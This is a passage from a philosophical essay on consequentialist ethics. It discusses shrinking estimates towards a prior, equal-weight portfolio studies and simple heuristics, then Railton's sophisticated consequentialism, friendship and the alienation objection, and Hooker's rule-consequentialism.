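Statisticians call this shrinking the estimate towards the prior. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. The official estimates that a new programme is worth 10, with an error variance of 9, so the estimate shrinks to 10 × 1/(1 + 9) = 1. The official's estimate for a more familiar programme is only 4, but its error variance is 1, so it shrinks to 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2. The familiar programme is therefore the better choice. If the prior is correct, an agent who chooses by adjusted estimates will not be disappointed on average.

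This is a good reply on behalf of direct aiming. An expected value should take account of everything the agent knows, including how often promising programmes fail. The official's estimate of 10 was therefore not the new programme's expected value, and the official can correct the mistake by estimating better, without giving up estimates.

Its weakness is that the agent needs a prior, and the choice may depend on which prior they use. If the prior variance in the example is 9 instead of 1, the estimates shrink to 5 and 3.6, so the official should choose the new programme after all. Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities are supposed to come from. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay on choosing what to fund, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people poorly understand their own uncertainty. An official with records of several hundred past programmes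 can measure how much their value varied, but someone comparing untried projects mostly has to guess.

### Equal shares and other simple rules

Someone who follows a fixed rule gives no weight to their estimate of the case, a naive direct aimer gives it full weight, and shrinkage gives it partial weight. Investors face the same choice and have decades of data on how each approach has performed.

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to find the portfolio with the best balance between average return and variance, given the true averages, variances and correlations of the assets' returns. Investors have to estimate these from past returns. A much simpler rule, known as 1/N, is to divide the money equally between the N available assets. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this rule with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. For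 each month tested, they estimated each model's inputs from a fixed number of preceding months, usually 120, and recorded how the resulting portfolio did that month.

None of the 14 models did consistently better than equal shares. One measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of returns. An earlier draft, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *1/N* (2006), gives figures for a set of US stock sectors. Markowitz's method would have achieved a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 if investors had known the actual averages, variances and correlations of returns in advance. Equal shares achieved 0.19, and Markowitz's method with estimated inputs achieved only 0.08.

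The draft also shows how small errors can have such large effects. Suppose two assets both have an average annual return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. But if an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, following the method would mean putting 635% of the money into it and betting 535% against the other. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that someone choosing among 25 assets would need over 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, before Markowitz's method could be expected to beat equal shares, and over 6,000 months with 50 assets.

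Several of the models already included some form of shrinkage. One shrank the estimated returns towards a common value, but it had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal shares on only one of the draft's datasets, by a margin that could easily have been luck. The shrinkage was too weak, so the portfolios stayed close to those based on raw estimates. This is a practical problem for the direct aimer's reply, because an agent can know that estimates need discounting and still discount them too little.

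*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that equal shares look better than optimised portfolios only because researchers estimate expected returns from short, recent stretches of data, which often gives implausible figures. In the paper's tests, optimised portfolios usually did better, even with simple inputs. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) finds that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising.

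Later data partly support both sides. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original comparison with returns up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat equal shares throughout. But in 19 of 72 comparisons, one of the original strategies had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal shares, compared with five cases in the original study. At the 10% significance level they used, about seven such results would be expected by chance if all the strategies were equally good. They think the increase is probably due to more volatile markets.

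Gelmini and Uberti also tested the strategies using all earlier data instead of only the latest 120 months. On a set of US industries, this raised the Sharpe ratio of Markowitz's method from 0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.22 for equal shares. On the stock sectors, the method still did worse than equal shares, with a ratio of 0.12 against 0.22. The defenders are therefore right that more data can make a great difference, but it isn't always enough for Markowitz's method to beat equal shares.

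Mixing a fixed rule with estimated weights sometimes works better than using either alone. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined 13 forecasts of US stock returns using equal weights, weights chosen to minimise past errors, and a mixture of the two in proportions set by the data. For forecasts one month ahead, both pure methods could do worse than predicting the historical average, while the mixture did better than that average in every version of the test, reducing the squared error by up to 5.41%. The best mixture at this horizon was close to equal weights. For forecasts one or two years ahead, it moved away from equal weights, and versions of the error-minimising weights did best.

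Feng and colleagues also prove that equal weights minimise variance if and only if the sum of a forecast's error variance and its error covariances with all the other forecasts is the same for every forecast.

Psychologists have found similar results for judgments that aren't about money. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, trace this work back to 1974, when Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that a formula giving every clue the same weight can predict better than one with statistically fitted weights. Gerd Gigerenzer's research group later tested even simpler methods. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein used 20 data sets to compare ways of judging which of two options scores higher on some measure, such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. One method, "take the best", checks the clues one at a time, starting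 with the most reliable, and decides by the first clue that favours either option. Another, multiple regression, is a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together.

On the data used to set them up, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%, while counting all the clues equally scored 69%. Regression could fit the first set of data more closely, including patterns that were there only by chance. The margins are modest, but take-the-best used far less information.

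*Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty* (Mousavi and Gigerenzer, 2017) argues that a rule of thumb can only be judged in the environment where people use it. Simple rules tend to do relatively well when outcomes are hard to predict, data are scarce, there are many options, or the available clues mostly give the same information. Portfolio optimisation does better in roughly the opposite conditions, when data are plentiful, assets are few, and the best portfolio has a large true advantage over equal shares.

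### From portfolios to moral choices

These conditions suggest when to trust direct estimates in ethics. Jill, the doctor with three drugs, could rely on rough figures because she had few options and the gap between them was large. A doctor who ranks hundreds of similar drugs by one small trial each is more like the investor with 50 assets, and should distrust the top-ranked drug.

In most moral choices, though, people know less than investors do. Mousavi and Gigerenzer distinguish risk, where people know all the options, consequences and probabilities and can calculate the best choice, from uncertainty, where they don't know all of these or can't calculate the best choice. They point out that Leonard Savage, who developed the standard theory of expected utility with subjective probabilities, didn't think it applied to planning a picnic, because nobody can list in advance everything that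 might happen. The same is true of most careers, friendships and public policies. An agent can still make rough estimates in these cases, but has more reason to doubt them.

It also makes rules harder to test. Investors see their returns every month, but an official may never find out how well most patients' lives went, and so can't easily estimate how often making an exception was a mistake. Moore's restriction to established rules helps somewhat, because people have had time to notice the bad effects of those rules. But a rule's survival is weak evidence that it is good when the people it harms have no say, as when laws and customs supported slavery for centuries.

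The errors may also differ in kind. The usual formula for shrinkage assumes that an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If the official overrates a favourite treatment by 4 units, halving every estimate still leaves it 2 units too high. To remove the bias completely, the official would have to know its size and direction, which people often can't see in themselves. The case for rules is therefore stronger where self-interest is involved than the investment results alone would suggest.

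How well a rule works also depends on how other people react to it. An investor with a modest sum can follow the 1/N rule without anyone else noticing, but moral rules often work because other people know about them and rely on them. The portfolio studies don't measure this benefit. But people can also exploit a rule they can predict. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that simple rules fail in just these competitive situations, and that catching a liar is a different problem from catching a ball.

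Hertwig and colleagues question this, because sophisticated reasoning can also fail when outcomes depend on what other people do. Game theorists usually recommend a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. But following an equilibrium strategy may be a mistake if the other players don't follow theirs, and many games have several equilibria. A much simpler method is to pick the action with the highest average payoff across everything the other player might do. This requires no guess about how the other player reasons, but it also means ignoring obvious signs that the other player is lying.

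Finally, the optimizer's curse affects the choice of rules as well as acts. The best-looking of ten rules will probably turn out worse than expected. But people can judge a rule by its results in many cases. If the errors in each case are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the error in the average over 100 cases has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The best-looking of ten equally good rules would then be overrated by about 0.15, compared with 1.54 for the best-looking of ten acts. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that recur in every case. An official who wrongly believes that a longer life is always better will overrate any rule that prolongs life, however many cases they examine.

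## Friendship, projects and other aims besides the overall good

A fixed rule changes how an agent chooses, but it needn't change what the agent wants. The official who keeps to the queue may still care only about well-being. But people can get some goods only by wanting something else. Someone who saw friends only to raise the world's total well-being would probably be poor company, and the visits would do less good. Railton explained how consequentialists can have loyalties and projects without giving up consequentialism. He worked out the idea first for people who want only their own happiness.

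### The paradox of hedonism

A hedonist whose one ultimate aim is happiness may notice that people who think less about being happy, and treat their friends less as a means to it, are happier. This is the paradox of hedonism. Railton calls it a practical paradox, not a logical one, because trying to be as happy as possible involves no contradiction but may not succeed.

He distinguishes two views that are easy to confuse. Subjective hedonists hold that people should, whenever possible, try to determine which act seems likely to make them happiest, and do it. Objective hedonists hold that people should do what would in fact make them happiest, even if this means not thinking about happiness at all. A *sophisticated* hedonist aims at the happiest life available but isn't committed to calculating. They might look at happy people with similar temperaments, find that many are loyal to their friends,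 and try to become a loyal friend. Learning only to seem loyal wouldn't help, because that isn't what makes those people happy.

Railton's simplest example is a competitive tennis player who is so preoccupied with winning that he plays below his best. A professional advises him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. He gradually becomes absorbed in playing, enjoys it more and plays better. He doesn't deceive himself, since he knows he wants to win and would have dropped this approach if it hadn't helped. But if he caught himself thinking that only winning mattered, he would take it as a sign that his old habit was returning.

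Railton argues that a person can value a friend for the friend's own sake even if they would end a friendship that made them unhappy. He thinks that denying this confuses the strength of a commitment with its structure. People value something for its own sake if it gives them reasons to act that don't depend on their other concerns. Those reasons don't always have to outweigh all others. If they did, nobody could love both a spouse and a child for their own sakes, since at most one of these commitments could always come first.

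### Does pursuing happiness lower it?

In *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating*, Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003) tested the paradox by having people listen to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*. Those who tried to make themselves as happy as possible ended up less happy than those who just listened. Continually monitoring their happiness also made people less happy.

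Two studies of women, published by Iris Mauss and colleagues in 2011, suggest that valuing happiness does most harm when circumstances favour happiness. In the first, women who valued happiness more were less happy, but only if their lives were not very stressful. In the second, the researchers led some of the women to value happiness more. These women responded less positively than a control group to material meant to make them happy, but no differently to material meant to make them sad. Their disappointment at their own feelings helped to explain the result.

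The harm may extend to relationships. *The pursuit of happiness can be lonely* reports that people who valued happiness more recorded more loneliness in two weeks of daily diaries. In an experiment, inducing people to value happiness made them relatively lonelier, as measured by self-report and levels of the hormone progesterone.

Later results are mixed. Hansenne (2021), in *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, surveyed 683 people, three-quarters of them women. Those who "prioritize positivity", meaning they seek out activities likely to make them feel good, tended to be happier, more satisfied with life and less depressed. People who placed a very high value on happiness partly showed the opposite pattern. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, a study of Spanish women, found that those who valued happiness more had more negative feelings, but it found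 no significant overall link between valuing happiness and its other two measures of well-being. *Do people who highly value happiness tend to ruminate?* found that people who value happiness to an extreme degree often dwell on their thoughts.

Many of these results come from surveys taken at one time, which can't show what causes what. Unhappy people may value happiness more because they lack it. PsyPost's *New psychology research untangles the links between valuing happiness and well-being* quotes a warning that the correlation differs between cultures, and that people in East Asia may seek happiness more through balance and harmony than through pleasure. Researchers have begun to separate aspiring to be happy from worrying about whether one is happy enough, and the worrying seems to be the harmful part.

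This evidence supports the tennis player's approach better than it supports giving up on happiness. A person who prioritizes positivity might choose a walk with friends because it will probably be enjoyable, and then pay attention to the friends. Straining to feel happy and checking whether one is happy yet seems to backfire. However, these studies concern people's pursuit of their *own* happiness, so they apply to consequentialism only by analogy. Someone who aims at everyone's well-being has less reason to keep checking their own mood.

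### Juan, Linda and the counterfactual condition

Railton applies the same distinction to morality, contrasting subjective and objective consequentialism. Subjective consequentialism requires agents to aim directly at the good in every decision. Objective consequentialism judges acts by what they would in fact bring about, regardless of how the agent chose them. A sophisticated consequentialist is committed to leading a life that is objectively best in this sense, but isn't attached to any particular way of making decisions.

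Sometimes the reason not to calculate is obvious. A timid employee may know that if he deliberates about whether to ask for a raise, he will lose his nerve. A tightrope walker who is halfway across shouldn't reflect on the value of concentration. Railton's main example is a marriage. Juan does a great deal for his wife, Linda, and when a friend asks why, he says that he loves her. The friend then asks about the needier people he could help. Juan answers that close relationships are among the best things in life, that nobody could have them if everyone kept asking who was neediest, and that people who try to save the world alone tend to burn out. He also accepts that family can't always come first.

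Juan is a sophisticated consequentialist because he meets what Railton calls a counterfactual condition. Although he usually acts out of love, he would seek to lead a different sort of life if he didn't think his own was morally defensible. He can meet this condition without thinking about the overall good when he helps Linda, and even if some of what he does for her isn't for the best.

Suppose Juan and Linda live apart and meet every other weekend. One week she seems low, so he makes an extra trip to see her. He knows that sending the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a village suffering from drought would have done more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. Railton says that Juan acts wrongly in making the trip. But Juan may still have the character he ought to have, because if he were the kind of person who would send the money, he would be less devoted to Linda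 and might become more cynical and self-centred.

Suppose Juan's devotion leads him to make five choices a year that each do 2 units less good than an alternative, for a total loss of 10 units a year. A less devoted Juan would avoid this loss but do 15 units less good a year in the rest of his life. The devoted character is then better by 5 units a year, although all five choices are wrong. Juan would do even more good if he were devoted except on those five occasions, but he couldn't actually have such a character.

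Railton states the condition in two ways, and a person can meet one without meeting the other. His sophisticated hedonist would not act as he does if it were incompatible with the happiest life open to him, so whether he meets the condition depends on the facts. Juan's version depends on his beliefs, since he would change his life if he stopped *thinking* it defensible.

An agent can fail the first version without knowing it. Perhaps Juan would do much more good if he and Linda had moved abroad years ago, but nothing ever gives him reason to suspect this. He sincerely wants to live in the way that is best, but he doesn't. Railton accepts that people will almost never meet the condition perfectly, if only because they lack information, so a sophisticated consequentialist can only try to meet it.

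The second version can also fail without the agent noticing. Juan may feel sure that he would change his life if he came to think it wrong, when he would actually find excuses. His past behaviour can't settle the matter, because he has never been in that position. People who are deeply attached to a person or project are also likely to judge it leniently. The condition therefore protects others from a harmful loyalty only as far as the agent notices the harm and is willing to act on it.

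### Calculating and acting on the evidence

Juan, the tennis player and the tightrope walker all show that calculating can do harm. Forschler (2009) argues in *Truth and Acceptance Conditions for Moral Statements Can Be Identical* that this result is weaker than Railton thought, because "subjective consequentialism" can refer to two views. The first is that people should consciously deliberate with the aim of producing the best consequences. The second is that they should act in whatever way is most likely to maximise expected consequences, given their evidence and powers of reasoning. Forschler thinks Railton's arguments count only against the first.

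Acting as one's evidence supports differs from deliberating about consequences. A professional has told the tennis player that he will play better if he stops thinking about winning, so his evidence supports stopping. Someone who has learned to help at once in an emergency also acts as their evidence supports, and neither person deliberates about consequences at the time.

Forschler wants the second view to replace objective consequentialism. Railton argued that in ethics, as in other subjects, what makes a theory true is different from what makes it a good idea to accept it. Forschler replies that the comparison with science fails, because ethics is about whether people's responses to their situations are justified, not about facts that may lie beyond their evidence. This dispute is much the same as the one over whether Jill acts rightly in prescribing the safe drug, and it has just as little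 effect on what anyone should do. Railton says he could have made his main arguments in terms of expected value.

Juan's extra trip is a harder case for Forschler's second view. Juan knows that sending the money would do more good, so the trip goes against his evidence. But his evidence may support having the character that leads him to make it. Anyone who accepts the second view therefore still has to say whether it applies to single acts or to characters, and Railton's reasons for separating the two still apply.

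### The alienation objection

Some philosophers think there is a more basic problem than calculation. Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, argued that a good life needs harmony between what people value and what motivates them, and that modern ethical theories make this impossible. In his best-known example, a hospital patient thanks a friend for visiting. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue ethics* (1998) gives a version in which she replies that morality obviously required it. She has done the right thing, but the patient hoped she had come to see *him*.

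Bernard Williams gave a similar example, in which a man can rescue either his wife or a stranger. Williams said the man has "one thought too many" if his motive is that she is his wife and that morality permits people to save their wives in such situations. Woodcock (2010), in *Moral Schizophrenia and the Paradox of Friendship*, points out that the objection is to having a particular kind of thought in mind while dealing with a loved one, not to the number of thoughts.

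Non-consequentialists face this problem too. Railton describes Helen, who has supported her friend Lisa through a long depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen says that Lisa deserved it and that she owed it to her after all Lisa had done. Lisa might find this answer chilling, even though it appeals to duty and reciprocity rather than good consequences.

In *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, Baker and Maguire give a more general account of alienation. People are alienated from a friend, a community or themselves when something inhibits them from taking part properly in an ideal, such as an ideal of friendship. A moral theory is alienating if *accepting* it has this effect. A consequentialist who is never moved by the thought of the overall good might therefore still be alienated by other ways in which accepting the theory shapes their life.

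### A friendship kept on conditions

Cocking and Oakley argue that the objection applies to Juan even if his motives are faultless. A friendship, they say, also depends on its governing conditions, the circumstances in which each person would begin or end it. A sophisticated consequentialist would end any friendship that stopped serving the overall good. Cocking and Oakley think this disposition makes the friendship defective even if the friend never learns of it and the consequentialist never has reason to act on it.

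They compare the consequentialist with an ambitious philosopher who befriends a famous professor to advance his career. The philosopher comes to care about the professor, and doesn't think about his career when they are together. But he would end the friendship if it stopped being useful. Most people would say something is wrong here.

Baker and Maguire agree, but they grant that the philosopher really does care about the professor and might have to work hard to stop. They also doubt that every outside condition spoils a friendship. For example, a doctor in the days before long-distance communication specialises in a rare disease and may have to move overseas for good at short notice. The doctor and a friend both know this, so they won't buy a house together, but they can enjoy each other's company and help each other for years. The condition is moral, as it is for Juan, yet the friendship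 seems genuine.

Kapur (1991), in *Why It Is Wrong to Be Always Guided by the Best*, makes the stronger claim that accepting consequentialism is *logically* inconsistent with friendship, though she grants that consequentialists may be psychologically capable of it. Someone who loves a friend as an end regards the friend as irreplaceable, but a consequentialist must regard the friendship as having moral worth only as far as it serves the overall good. Kapur imagines a society divided into two hostile religious camps, where a friendship between members of different camps provokes violence. If ending the friendship would be for the best, she says, the consequentialist has no moral reason to hesitate and suffers only a personal loss.

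This claim goes too far. Railton counts several things besides happiness as good in themselves, including solidarity, so on his view ending a friendship loses something of value even when it prevents something worse. Many people who reject consequentialism would also give up a friendship to prevent killings, without concluding that they never valued their friend. Kapur does show that a sophisticated consequentialist can't be committed to a friendship regardless of its effect on the overall good.

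### How often to check

Mason (1998), in *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?*, replies to Cocking and Oakley that being ready to drop each friendship as soon as it stopped being optimal would itself spoil friendships. If real friendships are worth having, she argues, the consequentialist should have a general disposition in favour of friendship. On her reading, Railton's condition applies to this disposition. Juan should be ready to change it if it turns out not to be best, but he shouldn't ask of each friendship whether it is for the best.

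Woodcock (2010), in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, reports a counterexample from Robert Card. Someone whose friend tries to draw them into a life of crime and drug use should be able to end that friendship without first deciding to stop having friends. Woodcock adds the case of a friend in financial trouble who asks for help embezzling from innocent investors. A disposition too rigid to respond to such cases would be a poor one on consequentialist grounds.

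Woodcock concludes that consequentialists have to find a middle way. If they reassess their friendships too often, they lose what makes friendship valuable. If they almost never do so, they will sometimes stay loyal even when this seriously and obviously harms other people. The first danger applies to any benefit that Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan call "calculatively vulnerable", meaning that a person loses it by monitoring whether the behaviour that produces it is still worthwhile. Pettit's solution is to leave consequentialist reasoning dormant until something serious triggers it, such as a request to embezzle. A friend's being dull company for a month would not be serious enough.

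A good trigger, like the exception for crushing chest pain, is easy to recognise and involves high stakes. It also spares the agent from estimating the value of each friendship, which would be hard to do accurately.

How much room to give friendship is an empirical question, and the answer may be less comfortable than Juan supposes. Woodcock thinks that caring deeply about close family probably does good overall, but that long-term benefits are unlikely to justify spending a lot of time and money on distant friends while strangers are in dire need. He discusses Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, whose colleagues said he had very few close relationships and put his causes before personal loyalty. By 2010 Nader had worked this way for more than fifty years without burning out. He may be unusual, and he grew up in a stable and caring family, but his example shows that people can't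 assume they need all the attachments they have.

Kapur raises the related possibility that the best character for one person to have depends on how many others already have it. If nearly everyone is loyal to their friends, friendship as an institution is safe, and a few people could do extra good by being ready to sacrifice their friendships.

### Four consequentialist replies

Baker and Maguire assess four ways in which consequentialists might accommodate such ideals. One is to limit consequentialism to part of ethics and let personal ties justify exceptions. Another is to count a benefit to a friend as more valuable, relative to the agent, than the same benefit to a stranger. Either approach can leave room for friendship, but Baker and Maguire point out that it does so through a part that isn't consequentialist, whether this is a basic permission to favour one's own projects or a principle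 about who counts as close.

Global consequentialists apply a single standard separately to motives and acts. A friendly motive may well do more good than an impartial one, but Baker and Maguire reply that it needn't be the *best* motive available, since it might do more good to neglect one's family, make millions in finance and give the money to the poor. Even if the friendly motive is best, the theory may imply that someone should be moved most strongly to help a friend but should help a slightly needier stranger instead. An ideal of friendship normally calls for the motive and the act together.

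The remaining reply is to apply the standard to people's lasting commitments and let those commitments guide everyday choices, as Juan does. Baker and Maguire think this works better. They are optimistic that people can keep the levels apart. For example, a doctor may be devoted to patients while working partly to pay for opera tickets. Consequentialists can also go a step further and apply the standard to a general policy of having friends instead of to each friendship. But each such step leaves consequentialism with less influence over how people live.

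Baker and Maguire also think that people can be alienated from their own projects. Someone with a fulfilling career in education policy might calculate that they would do slightly more good by working in finance, which bores them, and donating to an education charity. A keen chess player might do slightly more good by taking up gardening instead, because other people could enjoy the garden. Baker and Maguire find it alienating for a theory to require these changes for a marginal gain.

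Uncertainty makes these examples less relevant in practice. Nobody can estimate the value of two careers accurately enough for a slight difference to mean much, and bored people often do worse work. A consequentialist who takes this into account will seldom have good reason to give up a fulfilling project for a small estimated gain. But this doesn't answer the theoretical objection, because the theory would still require the change if the estimates were known to be right.

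Baker and Maguire conclude that consequentialism can't by itself explain the authority of every plausible ideal, and should have at most a more modest place in ethics. Their argument relies on the premise that some ideals have authority that doesn't depend on their consequences. They find this extremely plausible, but a committed consequentialist can reject it and still learn from their cases which commitments people can keep while holding them only conditionally.

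### Caring about people directly

All these replies assume that a person who cares about a friend is aiming at something other than the overall good. Some philosophers reject this assumption. They hold that caring about particular people is already a way of aiming at value, so there is no need to defend friendship as a proxy.

Railton suggests part of this idea in a footnote. It would be odd to say that people value a friend because the friend helps to bring about friendship in the abstract. A friend is part of a friendship rather than a means to it, just as a happy afternoon is part of a person's happiness. Someone who thinks friendship is good in itself therefore doesn't have to treat their friends as instruments.

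In *The Alienation Objection*, Chappell (2023) extends this to well-being with what he calls the subsumption strategy. On this view, overall well-being matters only because each individual matters. When utilitarians say they want to promote it, they are summarising a vast number of separate desires, one for each person's well-being. So the right reason to visit a friend in hospital is that the visit would cheer him up. If a different act would do more good, there is stronger reason to do that, but this reason also comes from the particular people it would help.

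Chappell's view addresses a complaint that Railton's account leaves open. A sophisticated consequentialist visits a friend for the friend's sake but believes that the overall good justifies the visit, so the motive for the visit differs from the reason that justifies it. On Chappell's view, the motive and the justifying reason are the same.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that good people care directly about things like honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and children. He thought that a person whose basic motive was only to do what is right, whatever that turned out to be, would have a fetish. Smith was writing about moral motivation in general, but the same charge would apply to a consequentialist who cared about "maximising value" and not about anyone whose life went better as a result.

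The charge of fetishism is less convincing when people don't know what is good. The official whose drug would give a patient two more years but dull their mind might want whichever choice is really better for the patient, without yet knowing which it is. This desire isn't a fetish, and it gives the official a reason to keep thinking. A general wish to do what is right can do the same for someone who suspects that they care about the wrong things, but it becomes objectionable when it replaces concern for the people affected.

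Chappell accepts that his strategy doesn't cover everything. Sports and hobbies probably have value only because of the enjoyment and companionship they bring, and a player who kept this in mind might enjoy the game less. For such activities he recommends Railton's approach, in which a chess player can be absorbed in chess without believing that it matters in itself.

### Trade-offs under uncertainty

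Direct concern for people still has to guide choices between them. Suppose the official has a free hour and could visit either Ana, a friend, or Ben, a stranger, who are both in hospital. A successful visit would do either of them 10 units of good. The official knows Ana well and has an 80% chance of cheering her up, compared with 50% for Ben. If the official cares equally about both, visiting Ana has an expected value of 8 and visiting Ben 5, so the official visits Ana.

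Frank Jackson used this kind of reasoning to explain why consequentialists will often favour people they know. But Baker and Maguire point out that the reasoning makes a friend's claim depend on the agent's evidence. If a nurse tells the official exactly what Ben would like, and the chance of cheering him up rises to 90%, the official should visit Ben instead. Ana might reasonably hope that her friendship with the official would count for more than that.

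So the subsumption strategy explains how a consequentialist can have the right motive, but it doesn't justify giving friends extra weight. An agent who cared equally about Linda and the people in the drought-stricken village would send the money for the well. Chappell thinks people should "level up" by caring more about strangers, instead of caring less about their friends. He reasons that people see others' value more accurately when they attend to them closely than when they ignore them. This may be right about how much each person matters, but it strengthens the demands of strangers.

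Direct concern doesn't avoid the problems of estimation either. The official with two patients to visit has to multiply and compare like any other direct aimer. An agent who relies on feeling instead will probably make the familiar mistakes. For example, a clinic could spend its budget on treatment that is certain to save one patient, or on vaccinating 10,000 people who would each otherwise have a 3-in-10,000 chance of dying. The vaccine would save three lives in expectation. But few people can feel much about a risk of 0.03%, and it is easier to feel for a patient whose family is in the waiting room. Someone who cares equally about all 10,001 people needs to do the arithmetic to work out which option their concern supports.

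Chappell allows that people have to fall back on impersonal motives when their capacity for direct concern runs out, since nobody can feel personal concern for billions of strangers. People reach this limit sooner when their choices have distant effects. An act can change which children are born, so the people it would benefit may never exist if the agent chooses differently. The official can care about whoever will be living in the district a century from now, but can't direct that concern at any particular person.

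## What justifies a proxy, and whether the justification defeats itself

The defence of both the queue rule and Juan's devotion to Linda is that people who live by them do more good than people who work out what would be best each time. But following a proxy sometimes does less good than ignoring it would, and consequentialists disagree about whether following it is then wrong.

### Three judgments of one honest answer

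*The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker 2020) describes a boss who asks an employee whether she left work early the day before. She did, but nobody saw her go. A lie would almost certainly succeed, while the truth would annoy the boss and cause tension between them. No disaster depends on the answer. She has a firm habit of honesty, so she tells the truth, even though lying has the higher expected value.

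Nearly all consequentialists think she should have this habit, but they disagree about the rest.

| | Was the honest answer right? | What standing does the rule against lying have? | Should anyone blame her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-consequentialism | No, because lying would have done more good | It is a useful tool for deciding | Usually, only if blame would do good |
| Rule-consequentialism | Yes, because the best rules forbid the lie | It settles which acts are right | No |
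| Global consequentialism | No, because lying would have done more good | Following it is the best way for her to decide | Only if blame would do good |

Act-consequentialism and global consequentialism look almost the same here, and many philosophers accept both. But they can differ on what makes a decision procedure good. Bales judged procedures by whether they lead people to right acts. Hooker imagines two procedures that each lead to 1,000 acts. One leads to the best available act 990 times and to disaster ten times, while the other never leads to the best act but always comes close. If each disaster loses 1,000 units of value and each slightly suboptimal act loses 1, the first procedure loses 10,000 units and the second loses 1,000. A global consequentialist therefore prefers the second, although every act it leads to is wrong. An act-consequentialist could consistently prefer the first,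 but Hooker thinks that ranking procedures by value is truer to the spirit of the view.

Rule-consequentialists differ from both because they choose one code for everybody, whereas act-consequentialists fit the procedure to the person. Suppose most officials would do harm by making exceptions to the queue order, but one unusually careful official would do good. An act-consequentialist would tell this official to make exceptions. A rule-consequentialist might not, if there were no practical way to teach and enforce a rule that let only careful officials make them.

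### Hooker's case for rule-consequentialism

Hooker holds that an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes that the best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. He suggests a figure of around 90% rather than 100%, because rules about punishment would have no use if everyone accepted and obeyed the code, but real societies need them.

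This test counts more than the acts that follow from a rule. People feel safer when they know that others accept a rule against theft, and teaching any rule to children takes effort. Suppose a simple code would produce *n* units of value once people had accepted it, and a more demanding code would produce *n* + 5. If teaching the simple code uses up 1 unit and teaching the demanding one uses up 7, the simple code is better, by *n* − 1 to *n* − 2. Hooker leaves out the value lost in getting people to give up rules they already accept, because he doesn't want a society's sexism to count in favour of keeping sexist rules. An act-consequentialist reformer would have to count that loss too.

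Hooker expects the best code to forbid assault, theft, promise-breaking and lying. It would also require people to take special responsibility for their children and friends, and to make significant but limited sacrifices for strangers.

One argument for judging acts by such rules is that this has better results than judging each act separately. But an act-consequentialist can use the same rules to make decisions while keeping a different criterion of rightness, so this argument supports the rules only as a decision procedure. Hooker's main argument is instead that a moral theory should fit the convictions people still hold after careful reflection. Most people think it is wrong to murder someone even if the murder would do slightly more good than any alternative. Rule-consequentialists can agree, and can also give a single impartial explanation of why murder, theft and lying are wrong.

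Hooker also thinks act-consequentialists have an awkward view of blame. If they recommend blame whenever it does good, they might recommend blaming the employee for following the procedure they told her to use. They might even recommend blaming someone who followed the procedure and acted rightly. He grants that this is consistent, but finds it extremely counterintuitive.

### Collapse, rule worship and incoherence

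A long-standing objection to rule-consequentialism is that it collapses into act-consequentialism. David Lyons developed this argument in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). Suppose that stealing would do the most good in some situation. A rule that forbids stealing except in situations like that one would then have better consequences than a rule that always forbids it. The same reasoning applies to every other such situation. Once people had added all the exceptions, the rule would permit exactly the thefts that act-consequentialists require, and the more complicated theory would be pointless.

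Hooker replies that this compares rules by the effects of following them perfectly, when it should compare them by the effects of teaching and accepting them. Children would struggle to learn a rule with hundreds of exceptions. Adults who wanted something would be tempted to find an exception that covered it, and nobody could be confident that their property was safe. The assumption of perfect compliance also matters in the queue example, where officials who never misjudged a patient would gain an average of 0.5 units per case by making exceptions, but officials with the error rates given earlier would lose an average of 0.5.

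This is a good reply for people as they are, but it depends on their limits. It would be much weaker for Hare's archangels, who could learn any number of exceptions and would never misuse them.

J. J. C. Smart accused rule utilitarians of "rule worship". He thought it irrational to insist on keeping a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good. Hooker answers that the best code would include an overriding rule to prevent disasters, so a person should break a minor promise if that is the only way to save a life. This rule doesn't apply when breaking a promise would do only slightly more good, so it doesn't make the theory collapse into act consequentialism. The rule is vague about what counts as a disaster, especially when preventing one means harming an innocent person, but the philosopher Fiona Woollard argues that this vagueness doesn't weaken the theory.

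The disaster rule deals with the extreme cases, but Smart could still object in milder ones. The employee who tells the truth loses a little value for no gain on that occasion. Hooker thinks the honest answer is right even if she knows this.

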